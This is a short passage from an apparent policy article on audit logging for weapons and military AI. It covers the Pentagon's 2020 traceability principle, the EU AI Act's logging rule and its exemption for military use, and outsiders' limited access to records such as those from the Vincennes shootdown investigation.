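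Public rules appear to require much less than this. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted "traceability" as one of its AI principles, meaning that its personnel should understand the technology and its methods should be open to audit. The principle does not specify which changes of setting a weapon must record, and it may not cover older systems that don't use AI. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but exempts those used exclusively for military purposes. Armed forces may have stricter rules for particular weapons. The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown, for example, could compare the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. But those investigators worked for the American military, and outside inspectors generally have no right to see such records unless a government agrees to share them.
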